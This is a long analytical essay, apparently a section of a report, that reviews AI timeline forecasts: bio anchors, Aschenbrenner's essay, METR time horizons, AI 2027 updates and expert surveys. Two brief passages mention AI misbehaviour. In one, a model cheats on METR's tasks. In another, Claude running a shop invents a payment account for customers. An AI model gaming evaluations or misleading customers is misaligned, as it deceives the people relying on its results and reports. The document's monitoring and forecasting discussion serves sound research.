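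This is a good defence of using the model to estimate a rough latest date, provided that the wasteful method would work and computing keeps getting cheaper, but it supports the median much less. People in 1850 knew from birds that heavy things can fly, but nobody could have used the strength of a bird's muscles to predict when aeroplanes would arrive. Cotra published a median and probabilities for particular years, and people who had to plan naturally used them.

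### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) returns to the subject, relying on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, but most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's original.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close. Computing grew somewhat faster than she expected because she had not allowed for developers training their largest models for longer. Her big error was assuming that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Alexander attributes this to the image-recognition test being an old, easy task with few improvements left, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement.

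Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 in this threefold gap, and additional computing for about 1.3. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, or 300 billion times as much. In a simplified calculation, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches that level in about 21 years, in 2041, while growth of 10.7-fold reaches it in 11 years, in 2031. The full models differ in many details, but Crox got a similar result when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, whose median moved from 2043 to 2030.

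The mistake could have been seen at the time. In 2022 a reader of Cotra's update asked why she still assumed that algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, when newer data suggested one year. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out that the estimate rested on a single paper about image recognition. He thought the whole model depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, which turned out to matter less. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster progress in algorithms and criticised Cotra for using single values for such uncertain trends. Using ranges would have raised the forecast's probability of early dates.

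Alexander reports that removing every biological anchor except the medium-horizon one hardly changes the forecast date, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, since models can already do tasks that take people hours and AGI has not arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model gets feedback in training, which need not equal the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If a model that learned mostly from predicting the next token can do tasks that take people hours, that is arguably evidence for the short-horizon anchor, which would point to an earlier date.

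Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. Alexander thinks that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, and that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky predicted has not appeared. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 a modest change. But Yudkowsky argued that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and this now looks like the better forecast. It is harder to judge his claim that the brain's computing power cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive. The corrected model gives a plausible date, but the correction came from data on computers and algorithms rather than new knowledge about brains.

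That date has not yet proved correct either. Alexander says 2030 matches "the current vibes", meaning it agrees with what other forecasters now believe. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasting models based on computing now centre on the 2030s. They also warn that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against and that the influential models lack independent validation. Several of these forecasts use the same data on computing and algorithms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

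## A 2024 forecast that graded models as schoolchildren

Cotra used brains and genomes to estimate how much computing a transformative model would need. Leopold Aschenbrenner compared models to schoolchildren in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he published in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, though elsewhere in the essay he expects it to automate basically every job a person can do remotely.

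The essay's best-known chart shows effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, rising year by year. Labels on the right compare these amounts to human abilities, with GPT-2, from 2019, at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler. The line then continues upwards to an automated AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner based the grades on what had impressed people about each model. GPT-2 could write a half-coherent story about unicorns but could barely count to five. GPT-3 managed simple poems, marketing copy and a little code. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their own exams. He estimated that AI was developing about three times as fast as a child and wrote that "it'll be taking your job before you know it!" At that rate, four more years of progress would equal twelve years of a child's development,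 taking a 17-year-old to 29, old enough to have a PhD.

He called such comparisons "difficult and flawed" and admitted that GPT-4 was uneven. But he thought its raw intelligence was mostly there, and that most of its weaknesses came from obvious handicaps that developers could remove.

### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner counted the OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, then projected how many OOMs developers would add by the end of 2027.

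| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Removed handicaps | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Over a longer period, training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. Aschenbrenner found that algorithmic efficiency had improved at a similar rate in image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and a less certain estimate gave the same rate for language models. Together, these trends make effective compute grow tenfold a year. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so growth at that rate for the nearly five years to the end of 2027 gives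 roughly his 100,000-fold increase. He expected another jump in ability as large as the last one, because the previous increase of that size had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-schooler.

He called the removal of handicaps "unhobbling". Letting a model reason step by step, for example, could improve its performance on mathematics more than a tenfold increase in compute would. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time after pretraining alone and nearly 40% after further training and with better tools. These gains are hard to express in OOMs, and the chart leaves them out. But he wrote that without them the world might get "merely expert chatbots", so the growth plotted on the chart is not enough by itself to reach the chart's last label.

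Aschenbrenner also gave an argument for AGI this decade that does not depend on school grades. Nobody knows how many OOMs AGI requires, so he spread his uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. He expected about ten OOMs in the 2020s. After that, spending on a single training cluster would approach a trillion dollars and could grow little faster than the economy. If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it might therefore be a long way off. The argument is sound if growth slows as he expects, and it is compatible with quite different views of what the resulting systems would be like.

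He could also point to sceptics who had been wrong. In 2021, researchers released MATH, a set of competition maths problems. GPT-3 solved about 5% of them, and the researchers wrote that progress would probably require new algorithms. A year later the best model solved 50%, and by 2024 the figure was above 90%. This record is a good reason to expect models to pass the next exam, but a weaker reason to expect that they can do a job.

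### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner expected the next jump to produce a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a company would take on like a new employee. The agent would read internal documents, message colleagues, use the same software as everyone else and work independently for weeks to complete a large project.

To get there, he wrote, developers had to solve three problems. GPT-4 was like a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, so a model needed some way to learn a company's background, perhaps through a very long context window. It also had to use a computer as a person does, and to think for longer. He assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use coherently equaled a few minutes of work, and several million would equal months.

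An agent is "drop-in" only if its human abilities arrive together. Suppose an agent writes excellent code but cannot detect when it has misunderstood a request. Its employer has to assign someone to check the requests, change how the team hands out work and decide which projects the agent may work on. The agent may still be worth a lot of money, but the company has had to reorganise around it.

Aschenbrenner based an economic forecast on this difference. Businesses would struggle to fit intermediate models into their work, and the drop-in worker might arrive before they had finished. Much of the economic gain would then come suddenly, which he compared to a sonic boom.

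### Toner's objection

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner called the chart's labels "my least favorite Y-axis of all time". She considered it the clearest example of someone expecting the unevenness of AI to go away. In 2024, leading models answered about half the questions in GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Toner thought her three-year-old might manage the line task within a year, but would still be nowhere close to answering the science questions.

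Children's abilities develop together, so a child's school grade is a good guide to what else she can do. A model can acquire a graduate student's abilities before a four-year-old's, so its grade depends on which abilities someone chose to look at. Toner also gave examples from work. A Gemini model running an online T-shirt shop wrote a blog post about the technical faults it had encountered, but nearly all of them happened because it had clicked in the wrong place. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small office shop, sold metal cubes at a loss and sometimes told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

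Newer models may not repeat these mistakes, but Toner had four reasons to expect others. One is that reinforcement learning works much better on tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. It can take years to judge a business strategy. There is also no obvious way to score a plan for a child's summer that takes account of camps, friends and reviews, even though making one takes no great intellect.

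Another factor is whether the necessary information fits into a model's input. A codebase is already text, but one of Toner's colleagues, who manages the finances of a research centre at Georgetown University, has to know how to use several clumsy web portals, which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. A system built to do this job might be useless at another university.

Unlike scientists who use AI for research, military users also face an enemy with every reason to trick the model. A model good enough for the laboratory may therefore be unusable on the battlefield, even if the task looks the same.

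The last reason is physical work, which also plays a part in jobs that look purely mental. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they do not quite work and rebuilds them. Advice from an experienced colleague by video call would count as remote work, but it would draw on decades of handling equipment.

This last reason weakens the forecast least, because Aschenbrenner had said that robotics might take longer. The difficulty of getting information into a model is more serious, since onboarding was one of the problems he expected developers to solve. He was probably right that a longer context window helps, but it helps much less if the information is in people's heads.

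Toner stressed that AI could stay uneven and still eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could still cause severe disruption soon. She wanted forecasters to pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive, because that affects who gains power and who loses a job. She also doubted that a drop-in worker would appear before less complete systems had transformed a great deal. If she is right, companies that reorganise around uneven AI will do well, whereas a company that expects the drop-in worker to come first might sensibly wait.

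### Whether AI can fill its own gaps

Toner reported the reply that once AI can do AI research, it can improve itself at whatever it does badly, and the gaps will close. She allowed that this might be right. On this view, the AI would not have to be human-like, or even able to do most jobs. Aschenbrenner thought that automating one job, AI research, would be enough. He described it as reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

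He expected the number of such researchers to be enormous. By 2027, he estimated, a company's chips could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. At a human pace of 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that is:

10¹² / 6,000 ≈ 170 million researchers

He rounded this to 200 million and set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving 100 million. But those 100 million would share limited computing for experiments, so he predicted that progress would become about ten times faster, not a million times.

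His essay also discusses an obstacle that Anthropic has since met. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. Even if AI did 70% of the work instantly, the total speed-up would be only 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck.

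In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale comes from Epoch AI and has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it.

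Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to supervise it. Anthropic also rated itself, using internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

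Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that handing a quarter of the work to AI had a fairly modest effect on progress. The effect could grow. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's claims about earlier models, warned that research could accelerate substantially well before full automation. It also questioned surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them, because people find this hard to estimate.

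OpenAI made a similar claim that month. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities. The security news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. The word "intern" also refers to a human stage, and it suggests a set of abilities that people usually have together. Most human interns who could be trusted with several days of work would need less help with a task that takes a few hours.

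Independent evidence is much scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases is a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the agents did well on research work that a computer can check and badly on work that requires judging what counts as a good result.

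Toner predicted this unevenness, and it occurs within the job that was supposed to remove it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes faster progress on work that is easy to check. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later, but no comparable score exists for choosing a worthwhile research question.

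The reply could still prove correct, since it concerns what happens after AI can do the whole job, and the share that Claude leads rose very quickly. But even a hundred million automated researchers would have to learn how Georgetown's finance portals work. Some gaps exist because AI lacks access to information or the chance to practise, and more research into algorithms might not provide either. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown centre where Toner works, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release.

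### Grading the forecast

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a post on his personal blog, Dubach (2026) checked the essay against events up to May 2026. He found that most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but its political predictions, such as a government takeover of the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028, mostly had not. The forecasts relevant to human-like AI stood as follows in late 2026.

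| What Aschenbrenner expected | What had happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data | Right so far |
| GPQA falls within a generation or two of models | From about 60% to 94.3% by May 2026, in Dubach's account | Right |
| Models gain by thinking much longer before they answer | OpenAI released o1 three months after the essay | Right |
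| Scarce electricity limits the growth of computing | Waits of up to six years for large gas turbines, as Dubach reports | Right |
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True of many exams, and of much mathematics and programming | Right on tests, unclear for jobs |
| Agents that resemble coworkers by 2027 | About 30,000 at work at once inside Anthropic, according to Mint | Partly right, and early |
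| An automated AI researcher by 2027 | No fully autonomous work in Anthropic's index | Open |
| Drop-in workers for basically all remote jobs by 2027 | No public evidence of one | Open, but unlikely |

Aschenbrenner deserves some credit for his correct predictions. He described what reasoning models would be able to do before they existed, although Dubach thinks a careful reader of industry analysis could have worked out most of the rest. The correct predictions mainly concern inputs and test scores, however. They confirm that he extended the trends correctly, but do little to support the comparison with school grades, which he needed to get from those trends to predicting an AI worker.

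Even the agents at Anthropic are not much like new colleagues. Mint reports that software checks every action before an agent carries it out, a second system reviews the records afterwards, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases a week. Anthropic has built many systems around its agents, as Toner expected successful adopters to do, and it did so for AI research, which is mostly text and code and should be among the easiest jobs to automate. If agents need this much supervision there, they would have to improve a great deal to become drop-in workers for every remote job by the end of 2027.

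In an optional section, Aschenbrenner gave a slower schedule that allows for uneven abilities. In 2026 or 2027, an automated engineer with blind spots would make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A year later, systems would automate more than 90% of the job, and by 2028 or 2029 research would be ten times as fast. The evidence from Anthropic is compatible with the beginning of this schedule, though nobody outside the company can confirm the speed-up. The next step is much harder than Anthropic's own figure of 90% might make it seem, because that figure includes all the work in which Claude only collaborates with a person.

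## Measuring AI by the length of human tasks

Aschenbrenner estimated how much work a model could do by converting its tokens into minutes of human thought. Since March 2025, METR has measured something similar more directly, by finding how long a task can take a person before a model becomes more likely to fail at it than to succeed. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, have used METR's results to predict when AI will be able to replace programmers.

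### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. The model attempts each task six times, and a program usually scores the results.

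After collecting results on more than a hundred tasks, METR fits a curve to them, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so it is S-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic time axis. It crosses 50% where t equals h.

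Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. The curve that fits both results has b = 1 and h = 60 minutes:

1 / (1 + 15/60) = 0.8

1 / (1 + 240/60) = 0.2

The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and the same curve gives it a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take people about 36 seconds.

Real models have a similar gap. tdo (2025), in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's first results for GPT-5 as a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but 25 minutes at 80%. A 99% horizon might be the most useful figure for an employer who has no time to check the work, but METR does not publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

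A 50% horizon also describes a model's success rate across tasks of that length as a group, and its chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
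|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. This raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 137 minutes to 214. A correction in March then lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

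From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, or about eight doublings, one every four and a half months. Growth was slower before that. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The January 2026 estimates gave doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing costs and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

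The newest figures are the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because most of its tasks took people eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she adds that METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, which is too wide a range to be of much use to a forecaster.

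In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. For example, METR's average human times leave out failed attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested, the doubling time could be wrong too.

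Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI, and found that it does not. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration since 2024.

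### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 16 hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The inference comes naturally because a person who can finish a two-day programming project can usually also handle two days of email, scheduling and meetings.

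METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon is 16 hours in software but a thousand times shorter in another field, it can manage tasks there that take a person about a minute.

The human times also come from people new to the project. METR compares them with new hires or freelancers, who need much longer than a colleague who knows the code. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that models could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

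To test how much messiness matters, METR rated the tasks in its original paper for features such as a lack of clear feedback or a situation that changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they were improving on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones.

In a later study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it could go into the project unchanged, because of problems such as missing tests, missing documentation or code that was hard to maintain. In 2026, METR asked maintainers of such projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A model's horizon would be considerably shorter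 if success meant code that a colleague would accept.

Evidence from inside the AI companies points the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So even in October, the 50% horizon on this work was probably only two or three hours, although Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks in March. The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models.

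In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on the required success rate. A curve of METR's type, fitted to OpenAI's two figures for each month, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grows, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Two data points are very few for a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range OpenAI reported. But Naam also finds slow growth in his own comparison, which uses 80% success. If the pattern is real, agents are attempting longer tasks with some success while their reliability on short ones improves much less.

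METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by these results.

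### What the measure gets right

Most of these objections are to how people interpret the chart. The measure itself does not depend on AI being human-like, because it uses human time only as a unit of difficulty. An engineer can rate an engine in horsepower without thinking that it resembles a horse. METR says that when models can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go instead of revising it.

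The chart has also tracked real gains. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month, and in May METR reported at least 16 for Mythos Preview. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. Programmers noticed the change too, and by early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. OpenAI's figures for real research tasks are much lower than METR's, but they also show improvement, with success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

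It is less certain how far the trend extends beyond software. An analysis by Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The chart is therefore good evidence that models will be able to do longer programming tasks next year, but much weaker evidence of similar progress in other kinds of work.

### How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date

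In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that could do almost all remote jobs had once been 2027. But *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, explains that by the time he and his colleagues wrote the scenario, they were using that date to illustrate how things might go if AI arrived early. Many news reports treated the scenario as a firm prediction.

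In its later forecasts, the group first predicts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group chooses the time horizon it thinks this milestone requires, then estimates when models will reach that horizon.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because newer models continued the fast trend. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

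A simple calculation shows how much these two judgments matter. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, so the number of doublings needed to reach one year is:

log₂(120,000 / 25) ≈ 12.2

If each doubling takes four months, the doublings take 49 months in total, which gives September 2029. With the older assumptions of a three-working-year target and 5.5 months per doubling, the date is December 2031. Part of this two-year difference comes from METR's data, and the rest comes from Kokotajlo's impression of one model.

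Both dates are later than his medians because the group's model allows for AI that speeds up its own development and for horizons that grow faster than exponentially, rather than assuming steady doubling. The usual argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so beyond some length a task requires no new skills. This is true of people, who keep learning as a project goes on, but less clearly true of an agent that forgets what it has learned or lets small errors build up. The forecast can therefore depend on an assumption about how human-like AI is, even though the measure itself doesn't.

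Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". They say it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. In August they therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It estimates how long the extra speed (0.5 if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast) takes to double, then extends the trend. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

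### From coding to everything else

An automated coder would still be far from an AI that can do any job. The group places another milestone between the two, the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

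Getting from one milestone to the next requires three assumptions that can't be tested by measuring time horizons. The first is that automated programming speeds up research substantially, even though experiments still need computing power. The second is that models acquire what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. The third is that these automated researchers can build AI that is good at everything else, the claim Toner had doubts about. Together, the assumptions imply that AI will close most of its gaps soon after it masters programming and research.

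In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as their group's scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the scenario's.

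The scenario overestimated time horizons, among other things. A commenter in tdo's thread read the scenario's curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 and doubted that any model would reach it. Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon at that point, had a 50% horizon of only about five hours, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly well below four.

### The November 2026 forecast

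Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their forecasts several times in 2026, but the milestones also changed, so the dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, quoted by Forethought in 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
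| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| The whole group, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| The whole group, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

A single date doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In the forecast in the third row, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for such an AI, but gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then.

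The November change came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company, and not from time horizons. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive earlier forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. In *AI 2027*, the same acceleration comes five months later.

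The new evidence is a good reason to expect earlier dates, but it is hard to say how much earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the group's methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but many of them rely on Anthropic's data and could be wrong in the same way. Sarma and colleagues had recommended independent stress tests for influential forecasting models, but the redactions make such a test difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the group was right to move its dates forward, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

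Much now depends on AI's research taste. When the group kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, AI in the typical run had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Ten days after this forecast, METR reported that its staff had found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is a fair test of research taste, and a median researcher in the field would presumably design a useful one occasionally. But METR tested public models, while the acceleration at Anthropic involved unreleased ones, so both findings could be right. Giving the unreleased models the same task would show whether they have the judgment the forecast assumes.

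## Expert surveys that give different dates for similar machines

Kokotajlo's group is a few people working largely from the same data. Surveys collect far more opinions, and journalists often quote them as the view of the field. But the dates vary widely between surveys, and between questions within one survey, even when the machines described sound similar.

### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", which exists once machines can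 do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The researchers put the two milestones 69 years apart, and the gap was larger in earlier surveys.

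| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

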